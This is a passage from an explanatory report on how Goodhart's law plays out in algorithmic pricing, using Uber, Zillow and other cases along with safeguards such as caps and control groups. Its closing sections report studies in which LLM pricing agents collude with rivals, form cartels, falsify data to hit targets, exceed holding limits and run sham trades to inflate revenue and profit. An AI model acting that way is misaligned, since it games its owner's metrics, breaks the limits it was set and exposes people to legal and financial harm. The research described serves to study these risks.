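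The first part is the price paid minus the algorithm's value and points to the volume target. The second is the algorithm's average error across all the homes it valued, including those Zillow didn't buy, which in this case would point to the market. The third is the algorithm's additional error on the homes whose owners accepted, which points to adverse selection. Suppose managers added 2%, the algorithm overvalued all homes by 5%, and it overvalued the homes Zillow bought by 6%. The overpayment would be 2 + 5 + 1 = 8%, and the primary variety would probably be extremal. Because the parts affect one another, as the earlier table showed, the investigator can use them to help explain what happened but not to predict how much each repair would save.

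When the records don't allow such a calculation and two varieties seem equally important, the investigator should name both and identify the document needed to decide between them. For Zillow Offers, that would be a log of the managers' additions.

### Disputes about the categories

Another investigator could reasonably classify parts of this case differently. Adverse selection could count as regressional because it begins with ordinary noise in the valuations, or as adversarial because agents exploited the resulting errors. The online critique *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* traces this ambiguity to the definitions, which are statistical for the other varieties but refer to agents for the adversarial one. This difference makes it hard to prove that the categories are mutually exclusive.

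The same critic finds the adversarial class extremely broad and suggests dividing it, for example by separating cases in which an agent corrupts the information that the principal receives. This would be useful in pricing, where agents with different aims don't always falsify data. The drivers at Reagan National Airport made the program count too few cars, while Zillow's sellers left its data alone and chose which offers to accept.

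In his reply, Manheim concedes that adversarial Goodhart was less clear than the other varieties and needed more work. He adds that in a later paper he treated every failure involving several agents as a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, "adversarial" describes who caused a failure, and one of the other labels can describe how it worked. An investigator can then call adverse selection both adversarial and regressional without contradiction. The drawback is that the four varieties are no longer mutually exclusive, so a count of cases in each would mean little.

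The critic also argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law. If taller people are better at basketball on average, choosing players by height will miss the best player, but height remains as good a guide as it was before. This objection has some force in pricing, but an investigator still needs the category to rule out luck.

### The main cases classified

The critic proposes testing the taxonomy by sorting many known examples. The table sorts the main cases discussed so far. High confidence means that no disputed fact is likely to change the classification, medium means that a disputed fact could change it, and low means that some evidence the test requires is missing.

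| Case | Classification | Confidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon fly book, 2011 | Not Goodhart: no metric | High | A seller may have tuned its multiplier |
| Penny sales on Amazon, 2014 | Not Goodhart: faulty software or a loop of fixed rules | High | Accounts of the cause differ |
| RealPage rents | Not Goodhart: the software served the landlords | Medium | The facts are still in litigation |
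| Re-tested web-page changes | Regressional | Medium | The re-tests used different websites |
| Uber, Sydney siege, 2014 | Extremal | Medium | Nobody has published how many drivers responded |
| Uber, London Bridge, 2017 | Extremal | High | The lasting harm to Uber is unknown |
| Uber, Sydney rail outage, 2023 | Extremal | High | It may combine both extremal forms |
| Spanish air fares after the Adamuz crash, 2026 | Extremal | Medium | The harm to the airlines is unknown |
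| Airlines' spiral-down effect | Causal | Medium | Estimates of the loss come from models |
| Instacart price tests, 2025 | Possibly causal | Low | No figures exist for lost orders |
| Log-offs at Reagan National Airport, 2019 | Adversarial | Medium | The scale rests on drivers' accounts |
| $1 Chevrolet Tahoe, 2023 | Not Goodhart: manipulation without a metric | Medium | Training may have rewarded agreement |
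| Project Nessie | Adversarial at most | Low | Rivals' rules and losses are unknown |
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Causal, with extremal contributing | Medium | The additions to offers are alleged, not proven |

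## Choosing a safeguard for each variety

When Garrabrant proposed the four varieties in 2017, he suggested remedies for each. He wasn't writing about prices, but most of the remedies can be adapted into pricing procedures. Several protect against more than one variety, however, and some interfere with each other.

### Shrinking estimates and confirming the winner

For regressional Goodhart, Garrabrant advises still choosing the option with the highest score but expecting less from it than the score suggests. A retailer can do this by shrinking each measured gain. In the twenty-price example, shrinking the gains changed the forecast but not the choice of price, because all the trials were equally precise.

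The choice can change when some trials were larger than others. Suppose the true effects of different prices have a standard deviation of 1%. Price A gained 4% in a small trial with an error of 2%, and price B gained 2% in a larger trial with an error of 1%. The expected true gains are

A: 4% × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.8%

B: 2% × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.0%

Price B is the better bet, although its measured gain was only half as large.

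The retailer can't observe the variance of the true effects but can estimate it by subtracting the variance of the error from the variance of the measured results. With only twenty prices, this estimate is unreliable. The true variance is 1, but the estimate has a standard error of about 1.6, so it could easily come out as zero or 3. With 500 past price tests, the standard error falls to about 0.3, so firms should keep the results of all their price tests, including the disappointing ones.

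The retailer then re-tests the winning price on a fresh sample and bases its forecast on the second result. This works only if the retailer re-tests a single price, because taking the best of five re-tested finalists would mean selecting on error again.

### Limits and automatic stops

The simplest protection against extremal Goodhart is a limit that keeps the program to prices the firm has already tried. With a limit of £40, the heater shop would have earned £800 a week, compared with the £240 it made at the untried price of £50. The shop can still explore by raising the limit £2 at a time and comparing sales with the forecast at each step. At £46, the first step above the mail-order firm's price, the demand line predicts 34 sales. If the shop sells only eight, it goes back to £44 after one bad week.

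A price limit isn't enough when the conditions are new. Uber may have charged 2.5 times the normal fare on many concert nights but never during a siege. The program therefore also needs a rule that stops it when its inputs are abnormal.

The trigger for this should be whether people are responding to the fare as the rule assumes, rather than high demand, because a concert and an evacuation both produce a rush of requests. In the forty-car example, raising the multiplier from 1 to 2 should bring 20 more cars and remove 20 requests. If there are still 40 cars once drivers have had time to arrive, or if requests have barely fallen, the program should hold the fare and alert a person.

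Uber has had people in that role for years. *Uber Tasks Centralized Response Team With Monitoring Prices During Disasters* (Edelstein, 2018) describes a command centre that can impose temporary price caps and suspend service. Five years later, surge pricing still ran for an hour during the Sydney rail outage before Uber capped it. Staff have to wait for news of an emergency, but the company's own data shows when riders keep requesting cars at ten times the usual fare.

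### Choosing at random among the better prices

Quantilisation means choosing at random among the better options instead of always taking the best one. It starts from a base distribution, which lists the options a trusted person might choose and how likely that person would be to choose each. The program ranks the options by the metric, keeps the top share q of the distribution, and draws from what is left. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact formula. If P(x) is the base probability of option x, then

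chance of choosing x = P(x) / q for options above the cut-off, and zero for options below it

Any options exactly at the cut-off share the remaining probability.

Suppose the heater shop's owner would use judgment to pick one of four prices, with the probabilities in the table. The demand line is accurate up to £45, and the program quantilises with q = 50%.

| Price | Owner's probability | Forecast profit | Actual profit | Quantiliser's probability |
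|---|---|---|---|---|
| £36 | 30% | £704 | £704 | 0% |
| £40 | 40% | £800 | £800 | 40% |
| £44 | 25% | £864 | £864 | 50% |
| £50 | 5% | £900 | £240 | 10% |

The quantiliser earns £776 a week on average. Pricing by the owner's judgment would earn £759, and a program that chose the price with the highest forecast would charge £50 and earn £240. A smaller q makes the quantiliser behave more like that program. With q at 20% it averages £708, and at 5% it always charges £50.

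The protection comes from dividing by q. With q = 50%, no price can be more than twice as likely as it was under the owner's judgment, so the average harm from bad prices can't be more than twice as large. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. But a pricing program draws repeatedly. With a 10% chance of charging £50 each week, the shop has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten weeks. The shop can survive a few bad weeks of heater sales, but the same odds would be alarming if the price drove customers away for good.

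Quantilisation also costs money when the forecasts are right. If the demand line had been accurate at £50, the quantiliser would have averaged £842 instead of £900, a loss of about 6%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which is about advanced AI in general, describes weaker optimisation as unlikely to be a cost-effective safeguard, because it restricts a system's planning everywhere, not only where there is danger.

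For a single price, a limit is probably the better choice. A limit of £40 earns £800 with no bad weeks, whether or not the line is accurate above £40. Quantilisation makes more sense when the program chooses among combinations of discounts, delivery fees and cancellation terms, which have no obvious tested range. The firm would then need a base distribution it trusts, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where one would come from. The firm's past decisions are the natural source, but they include its mistakes.

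### Random prices and a group that keeps the old ones

For causal Goodhart, Garrabrant recommends checking that the metric causes the goal before acting on the metric. In pricing, that means continuing to set some prices at random after the program launches.

A firm in no hurry can keep the price differences small, so that fewer customers notice them. If the heater shop's demand line held everywhere, weekly profit would be 900 − (p − 50)², so a price £5 away from the best one would cost £25 a week and a price £10 away would cost £100. The larger difference needs only a quarter as many weeks to measure the slope of demand equally well, so the total cost is about the same.

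To detect a slow loss of customers, the firm needs a control group that stays on the old prices for a year or more. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a chain with 200,000 regular customers raises its prices by 5%, gains 2.9% in revenue at first, and then loses an extra 1% of customers each month. If it keeps 10,000 customers on the old prices, and the standard deviation of customers' monthly spending equals the average, it can measure the difference between the groups to within about 1%. By the seventh month, revenue per original customer is 3.1% lower at the new prices than in the control group, about three times the measurement error.

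Keeping the control group costs the chain about 0.15% of its revenue at first, and nothing once the higher prices have started to do damage. The chain must choose the groups at the start and count anyone who leaves as spending zero. If it compares only the customers who still shop there, it misses those who left, the people it is looking for. Control groups of whole branches are easier to run and stop customers from comparing prices with the person next to them, but the chain needs many branches to average out local differences.

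Zillow Offers was primarily a causal failure, but it shows the limits of this remedy. Zillow could have left a random tenth of its offers at the algorithm's value. It would soon have seen that higher offers brought more purchases, but it would have learned what those purchases earned only after reselling the homes, and by then it had bought thousands more. Changing the target, for example to profit on homes already resold, would have worked in time.

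Changing the target helps with other varieties too. A metric closer to the goal leaves less error to select for and less for other people to exploit. If the heater shop counted revenue after refunds, its branch managers would gain nothing by selling to relatives on Saturday and taking the goods back on Tuesday. But closer metrics usually take longer to measure.

### Making manipulation unprofitable

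Keeping the rule secret from people who might exploit it is the easiest defence against adversarial Goodhart, but it mainly delays exploitation. Garrabrant doubted that it would work against very capable adversaries, and it can also fail against ordinary ones. Drivers at Reagan National Airport said they worked out how to create a surge by watching the fares.

The platform could instead make surges unpredictable. Suppose a brief log-off costs each driver $3 in missed trips and a surge adds $12 to the fare. Drivers would lose money on average by logging off only if the chance of a surge fell below 25%, so the program would have to withhold the surge in more than three in four sudden shortages, including real ones.

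A better design makes the program harder to manipulate. In the earlier example, 80 of 120 drivers logged off, and the program counted 40 cars for 100 requests. If it used the average number of cars over the past fifteen minutes, a two-minute log-off would lower the count only to about 109, too little to cause a surge. The drivers would have to stay offline for almost four minutes to cause any surge, and for the full fifteen to raise the multiplier to 2.5. Averaging also delays the surge when 80 drivers really go home, so passengers wait longer for the higher fare to attract replacements.

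The platform could also pay the normal rate to any driver who logged off in the same area just before the surge. Drivers who came from elsewhere because of the higher fare would still get it.

A seller facing strategic buyers can similarly make smaller price cuts after each refusal. Owners who know more than the buyer are harder to deal with. In the earlier home-buying example, where owners accept only offers above the true value, lowering every offer by 5% cuts the average overpayment from 4.0% to 2.6%, but the share of owners who accept falls from 50% to 16%. The company still overpays for every home it buys. It needs either to inspect homes before committing to a price, to learn what the owners know, or to look for owners who will accept less for a quick sale.

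### The New York agreement with Uber

In July 2014 Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to limit its fares in emergencies. Vaughan's *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing* reports that the three-year agreement applied the state's price-gouging law, passed in the late 1970s after a jump in heating oil prices. During an "abnormal disruption" of the market, Uber could not charge above its normal range of fares from the previous 60 days. City A.M.'s *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* adds that the range excluded the three highest prices charged on different days.

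Suppose the highest multipliers of the past 60 days, each from a different day, were 4.0, 3.5, 3.2 and 2.9. Leaving out the top three gives a cap of 2.9.

Uber adopted a similar policy across the United States. In *Partnership with American Red Cross to Support Cities and Citizens During Disasters*, it also promised to donate its 20% commission on surge trips during disasters. The cap limits how far the pricing program can raise fares, and the donation removes Uber's direct gain from raising them.

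Uber's cap is a tested-range limit that updates itself, so it varies by city and over time. A run of busy nights in December would be enough to raise the cap in January. When a snowstorm approached in January 2015, the cap was 2.8 times the normal fare in New York and 2.9 times in Boston, according to Fortune (2015), while Lyft said it would charge no more than double. A year later, for another storm in New York, Uber capped its cheaper UberX service at 3.5 times the normal fare and Uber Black at 2.8 times. Hahn's *Uber reaches deal with NY attorney general to cap surge pricing* gives no reason for the difference.

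Leaving out three days protects the cap from up to three freak evenings, but a fourth could still affect it. The table shows how the cap of 2.9 would change if the multiplier reached 5.0 on additional days.

| Additional days at 5.0 | Four highest daily multipliers | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0, 3.5, 3.2, 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 5.0, 4.0, 3.5, 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.0, 5.0, 4.0, 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 4.0 | 4.0 |
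| 4 | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.0 |

This safeguard against extremal failures creates an opening for adversarial ones, because four high prices paid on different days before an emergency would set the cap at the level they reached. The company could arrange this, and so could drivers who logged off together on four evenings. No account of the agreement suggests that anyone did, but anyone who knows the formula can work out how.

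A median is harder to manipulate. The attorney general's office later proposed comparing emergency fares with the median price at the same time one week earlier, the Madison County Courier reported. If 100 people took rides at the normal fare in that hour, a manipulator would need more than 100 additional high-priced rides to raise the median, and would have to know about the emergency a week ahead. But this benchmark depends on a single hour, so a concert the week before could distort it.

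### When a cap leaves riders without cars

The state has since made its general rules stricter. According to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Understanding New York’s New Price Gouging Rules* (2026), rules finalised in January 2026 treat any increase of more than 10% during a disruption as presumptive evidence of gouging. For a seller with more than 30% of the market, any increase creates a presumption that it broke the law. Sellers can defend themselves by showing that their costs rose. The law firm's summary doesn't mention the median benchmark for ride-hailing. BillTrack50's *NY A08940* (2025) shows that a bill to explicitly include for-hire transport in the price-gouging law was still in committee in January 2026. It is therefore unclear how strictly the 10% rule would apply to surge pricing.

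The forty-car example shows how much the level of the cap matters. The table compares the agreement's cap of 2.9 with a cap of 1.1, the most a 10% limit would allow if the benchmark were the normal fare.

| Conditions | No cap | Cap of 2.9 | Cap of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary busy evening | 70 rides at 2.5 | 70 rides at 2.5 | 42 rides at 1.1 |
| Riders have few alternatives | 80 rides at 3 | 78 rides at 2.9 | 42 rides at 1.1 |
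| Cordon, and riders have few alternatives | 40 rides at 7 | 40 rides at 2.9 | 40 rides at 1.1 |

The cap of 2.9 barely reduces the number of rides and saves the people behind the cordon more than half the fare. The cap of 1.1 saves them more, but nearly halves the number of rides whenever drivers can come.

The R Street Institute's *New York’s Failed Economic Case for Price-Gouging Enforcement* (2025) argues that such laws often do this kind of damage. The institute, a think tank, wants them repealed. Its main example is a hardware store in the small town of Chazy that had one generator during a 1998 ice storm. The store sent a truck to Vermont for 54 more, charged the cost of the trip to the last 14 buyers, and was fined for price gouging. The institute also cites a simulation in which a proposed federal law would have added nearly $3 billion to the harm done by Hurricane Katrina.

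These are reasons to worry about a tight cap, but they are weak objections to one like Uber's. The simulation assumed straightforward price controls, and the state objected to how the Chazy store divided its costs among customers, not to its recovering them. The institute itself cites research showing that petrol stations' margins often fell after hurricanes and that extreme increases were rare, so a loose cap would seldom have applied. Uber's *Severe Weather Update* (2015) warned of longer waits while the cap was in force, but attributed them to higher demand.

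A company can also avoid the conflict by capping what riders pay, but not what drivers earn, and covering the difference itself, as Uber did after the Sydney siege.

### Secrecy and the duty to disclose

Withholding the rule can conflict with the law when a price depends on personal data. Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" beside such prices. Mondaq's *Your Data, Your Price* explains that the law covers data that could reasonably identify a particular person or device and carries penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't cover ordinary surge pricing, and it exempts location data that ride-hailing companies use only to calculate fares from distance and time.

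The notice tells customers that a rule exists but not how it works, so it does little to help anyone exploit the rule. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission published a draft policy on personalised prices that calls for more disclosure. The draft was still open to revision in December, according to the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026). Under the draft, where customers wouldn't expect a personalised price, the seller should tell them that the price is personalised, what it is based on, and what types of data were used. The agency's example of a good notice, given in Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement On Personalized Pricing* (2026), says that the price reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on earlier purchases from the same account. Calling the price "specially selected" could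 be misleading.

Customers who read the longer notice learn that buying readily at high prices may lead to higher prices later. The agency wants customers to be able to act on this. According to the Alliance, the agency argues in its draft that people who don't know about personalised pricing can't respond by changing how they buy or by restricting access to their data. A seller might call the same response manipulation. A personalised pricing rule that works only while customers don't know about it is therefore a poor long-term choice, whatever variety of failure it is meant to prevent.

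The conflict doesn't affect every pricing rule. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC warns retailers to disclose when personal data shapes the prices* points out that a price that rises for everyone when demand increases isn't necessarily personalised. Uber could therefore keep the timing of its surge calculations secret from the drivers at an airport and still comply.

An outright ban removes the pricing rule, so there is no longer a rule to keep secret. New York's legislature passed such a ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026, and the governor had until the end of the year to sign it. WXXI News reports that the act would forbid discounts offered to get a customer to complete a purchase after putting an item in the cart (*NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*, 2026). Such discounts reward people who fill a cart and then wait, so the ban would incidentally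 protect sellers from one kind of strategic buyer. In November the New York City Council approved its own ban over objections from Uber and other companies (Tissera, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*, 2026).

Random price tests are harder to use because they can look just like personalised pricing to shoppers. In the Instacart investigation, which involved nearly 400 volunteers, 74% of the items had at least two prices. IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026) reports that Instacart called the differences negligible and attributed them to randomised tests, but ended the tests days after the findings came out. By that account, Instacart had to stop using the standard remedy for causal Goodhart.

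A firm can reduce the problem by randomising across stores or weeks, so that everyone in a store sees the same price on the same day. This may also help legally, because it doesn't require an account or device number. A firm that randomises by person usually needs one to keep each shopper in the same group, and a regulator could argue that the price then depends on personal data.

### How far the one-to-one match holds

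Each variety has a natural first remedy, but one procedure often addresses two varieties. If the retailer tests its winning price by offering it to new customers at random, the same trial checks for luck and confounding. A long-running control group does the same and also protects against slow erosion. Comparing airports with and without the program can also show what manipulation costs. A cap limits both the damage from an emergency and the reward for creating a false shortage. Averaging the number of drivers discourages log-offs and slows the rise in fares when an emergency begins.

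Other remedies protect against one variety and make another more likely. When a quantiliser draws a new price every day, customers learn to wait for a low one, which changes the demand its prices were based on. Riders who know that an automatic stop will freeze the fare after a flood of unanswered requests have a reason to send extra requests. If a lower limit is published, a patient buyer can keep refusing until the price reaches it.

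Optimising less may not protect a firm from all of these failures. *Embedded Agency* suggests that the four varieties tend to appear as optimisation power increases, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. That order is plausible for failures that come from the program's own search, but it fits failures caused by outsiders less well, since the drivers at the airport manipulated a fairly simple rule. *Embedded Agency* also observes that adversaries prefer to wait until testing is over, so a successful trial is weak evidence that nobody will exploit the program after launch.

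A firm that doesn't know which variety it faces should start with a loose cap, because a cap limits losses before anyone has found the cause. Once the firm has diagnosed the variety, it can add the main remedy for it and use the matrix to check what else that remedy affects.

| Safeguard | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial | Main cost or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink estimates | Main remedy | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Needs records of many past tests |
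| Confirm the winner on new customers | Main remedy | Little effect | Helps if prices are random | Little effect | Needs large samples |
| Cap prices or keep to the tested range | Little effect | Main remedy | Helps by keeping changes small | Helps, but people can game the formula | A tight cap leaves riders without cars |
| Stop when inputs are abnormal | Little effect | Main remedy | Little effect | Can backfire | People may trigger the stop on purpose |
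| Quantilise | Little effect | Helps | Can backfire if customers wait | Helps slightly | Gives up profit when forecasts are right |
| Set some prices at random | Helps | Little effect | Main remedy | Little effect | Customers may see it as unfair |
| Keep a long-running control group | Helps | Little effect | Main remedy | Helps to measure the loss | Results can come too late |
| Choose a target closer to the goal | Helps | Little effect | Main remedy | Helps | Takes longer to measure |
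| Withhold or randomise the rule | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Helps for a while | May conflict with disclosure duties |
| Make manipulation unprofitable | Little effect | Helps if it slows price rises | Little effect | Main remedy | Slower response to real shortages |

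## Applying the safeguards when a capable AI agent sets the prices

A capable agent plans, uses tools and chooses how to reach a pricing target. Most of the programs in the earlier cases could change only a price. An agent can also rewrite cancellation terms, add a fee, email past guests or make a proposal to a rival. These actions can help its owner, but they also give the agent more ways to raise the metric without helping the owner.

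### A target that room rates can't reach

Suppose the hotel from the earlier example lets such an agent set its prices and instructs it to raise monthly revenue by 10%. At the manager's prices of $100 on quiet nights and $200 on conference nights, a month with 20 quiet nights and eight conference nights brought in $224,000, so the target is $246,400. The best possible room rates would bring in $224,500, only 0.2% more than the manager's rates did.

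A program that controls only room rates would miss the target and do little harm, but the agent can reach the target in other ways while keeping the manager's rates for everything else.

| What the agent does | Revenue this month | What it costs the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Charges the best room rates | $224,500 | Nothing |
| Adds a $15 fee that guests notice only at check-out | $246,800 | Guests who feel cheated and don't return |
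| Sells 250 vouchers at $90 to guests who would have paid $100 next month | $246,500 | $25,000 of next month's revenue |
| Agrees with the hotel opposite that both will charge $115 on quiet nights | $249,800 | Legal risk |
| Swaps 150 empty rooms with another hotel, each billing the other $150 a room | $246,500 | Accounts that show sales without guests |

The voucher figure assumes that the hotel counts revenue when guests pay. The agreement figure assumes that the rival's higher price raises quiet-night demand from 80 − 0.4p to 92 − 0.4p. The fee raises revenue only because guests overlook it. If they saw it before booking, it would act as a $15 price rise and revenue would fall to about $222,700.

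The owner neither asked for these things nor ruled them out. Researchers have tested what language models do in similar positions, mostly in simulated businesses.

### High prices without an instruction to collude

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales, profits and notes, but the agents couldn't communicate. In this market the competitive price, at which neither firm gains by changing its price alone, is 1.47. The price that maximises the firms' joint profit is 1.92.

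The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the instructions warned against actions that undermine profitability than when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price.

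The agents' notes help explain this. The researchers reset finished runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the next step again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits, which in theory weakens collusion, barely changed the average price (1.685, compared with 1.689 without that instruction), and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often.

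The effect varies between models. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, DeepSeek-V3.1 also charged more under the first set of instructions, but under the second its average price was slightly below the competitive level.

Like algorithmic coercion, high prices that arise without an agreement usually benefit the firms, so they aren't a Goodhart effect. They can still hurt a firm whose rival behaves differently. When Fish and colleagues had two agents compete under different instructions, the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more.

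An owner who wants lasting profit within the law would not want an agent to make an explicit price agreement, because price-fixing between competitors is illegal in most countries. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has seen several models propose such agreements. In its Vending-Bench 2 test, each model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

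In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulation and that the price of bottled water had risen to $3. The company's *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often. But *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a Vending-Bench Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also reported that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

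Agents don't always keep these agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished that round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but TechFeed reports that figure as the model's score from running a business alone. An owner whose agent joins such an agreement may therefore take on the legal risk and still lose sales to the rival that proposed it.

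TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that a simulation doesn't prove a model would act the same way in a live business. There is less evidence from real shops. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude, persuaded the agent running their office vending machine to give steep discounts, and that the business lost money at first. Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco.

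### More offers for the same number of visitors

A capable agent can handle regressional Goodhart better than most managers. It can look up how many offers the hotel tried, estimate the error in each result and shrink the winning offer's estimated gain before reporting it. It can also leave out obviously bad offers.

But an agent can write a thousand offers as easily as twenty, and the number of people who visit the hotel's website stays the same. In the earlier example of twenty candidate prices, the true effects had a standard deviation of 1% and each measurement had an error of 2%. If the agent divides the same visitors among n offers, the variance of each error grows to n/5. The winner's expected true gain, in per cent, is then

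average highest of n standard normal draws / √(1 + n/5)

| Offers tested | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +4.2% | +0.8% |
| 200 | +17.6% | +0.4% |
| 1,000 | +46% | +0.2% |

With a thousand offers, the winner appears to raise revenue by 46% but is barely better than the average offer. Shrinking that estimate by a factor of 201 corrects the forecast to about 0.2%, but it can't recover the better offer that a smaller search would have found.

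The agent may also have a reason to leave the forecast uncorrected, because an honest correction lowers its score if the owner judges the agent by the gains it reports. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested how models behave when honest work misses a performance target. In one scenario, the model had to check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and prepare a journal submission. The models manipulated data or committed a similar violation in 66.7% of runs. In a technically similar scenario about renewing a research grant, they did so in 4.5%.

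Neither scenario involved prices, but checking whether a result passes a threshold is much like confirming a winning price. The gap between the two rates also shows that a good result in one setting is weak evidence of a good result in another. The owner should therefore have a separate system choose the new customers for the second trial and calculate the result.

### Emergencies and untried combinations

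A fixed rule can't distinguish an evacuation from any other rush of bookings. An agent that reads the news and guests' messages could recognise the evacuation and hold the price down, which would be an improvement on Uber's surge pricing during the Sydney rail outage. But an agent scored on revenue could use the news to raise prices sooner. None of the experiments described here tests how an agent prices during an emergency, so nobody knows which response is more common.

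*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what a capable agent can gain for its owner. Its simulated market has two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers, with bad weather at the farms and a festival that raises demand. Over 90 days of running one roaster, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 and GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369, while a fixed set of rules earned $3,163. Three of the eight models earned less than the rules, and each average comes from only three runs.

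An agent that controls the terms of sale as well as the price also leaves familiar conditions sooner. Suppose the hotel has tried ten room rates, always with the same terms. If the agent can combine them with five cancellation policies, four fees, three deposits and five booking messages, it has

10 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 3,000

possible offers, and the hotel has tried only ten of them. A cap on the room rate keeps the agent within the tested range of prices but leaves the other 2,990 combinations open. The hidden fee, for example, would pass a cap of $200 on the room rate and take a conference guest's bill to $215.

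The cap should therefore apply to everything a guest pays, and something other than the agent has to add up the total. *EAIR* (2026) shows that limiting each action separately can fail to control the total. Agents dealing with a simulated customer could each approve payments of up to $20, subject to a shared cap of $40 a quarter. The total exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs across ten models. In 47 of those 48 runs, several agents had each stayed within the $20 limit, but their combined payments exceeded the cap.

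Agents can also break a limit that they would refuse to break on request. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 economic tasks, including some with price ceilings. The sharpest result came from tasks that limited how much of a risky asset an investment agent could hold. No model exceeded the limit when the user asked outright for a breach, but when the agent had only a target for returns, two models exceeded it in more than 90% of cases and two others in more than 30%.

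The owner can test the hotel's agent by giving it a target that it can't meet within the price cap. This is a better test than asking it to exceed the cap, because the owner would learn little from a refusal. The newest model Ling and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4, so current models may do better or worse.

### Hidden fees and sham sales

A capable agent could plausibly also avoid the confounding that misled the hotel's earlier program, by reading the conference calendar or asking the manager why prices were high on certain dates. These experiments don't test that, but they do show that models can learn from their own price changes. In a market with one seller, Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents earned at least 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of periods after the first hundred.

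Understanding causes also helps an agent find ways to raise the metric without advancing the goal. Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, more than any model had reached in that time without a target. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed the same kind of trade as the hotel's room swap, with the two firms selling each other their coffee at about $1,000 a kilogram. When a second copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the other roaster, the two sold each other 30 kilograms at about 60 times the market price, and each recorded $30,000 in revenue.

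The researchers then applied the main remedy for causal Goodhart, which is to change the target. They chose net income, which should have removed the reason for such trades because each firm pays as much as it receives. But under the accounting rules, a sale counted as profit at once, while coffee that a firm had bought stayed on its books at the purchase price. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra each sold the other a kilogram of coffee for $12,000 and recorded almost $12,000 in profit. They then held on to this coffee at the expense of real business, and one of them turned down orders from both retailers because roasting would have used it up.

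Finally, the researchers wrote down unsold stock to recent market prices at the end of the run. For each model running the second roaster, the table shows how many of the three runs included a trade at an inflated price.

| Second roaster | Revenue target | Net income, no write-down | Net income, with write-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
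| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All runs | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

Each improvement to the target reduced the number of inflated trades, and the last one nearly eliminated them. But the two copies of GPT-6 Astra then manipulated the market price that the write-down used. Near the end of the run, they stopped selling one grade of coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the rule accepted.

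These results come from unusually strong pressure. The agent was told that it would be replaced if it missed the target, that every other measure was irrelevant, and that it could use any means. In the 90-day runs without a target, no tested model messaged the rival roaster or traded with it. In the Arena contests, however, models sometimes colluded without such a threat, so an owner can't rely on mild instructions alone to prevent collusion.

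The hotel can remove two of the false gains by changing how it counts revenue. If it counts a sale when the guest stays, vouchers for next month no longer raise this month's figure. If it leaves out sales to other hotels, swapping rooms with them no longer raises the figure either. The gain from the undisclosed fee would remain, because guests actually pay it. Ling and colleagues tested for undisclosed fees as one kind of deception, and violation rates for deception as a whole ranged from 7.0% to 28.1%. To detect the harm from a fee, the hotel needs to track whether guests come back, which takes months.

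### When the agent games its own target

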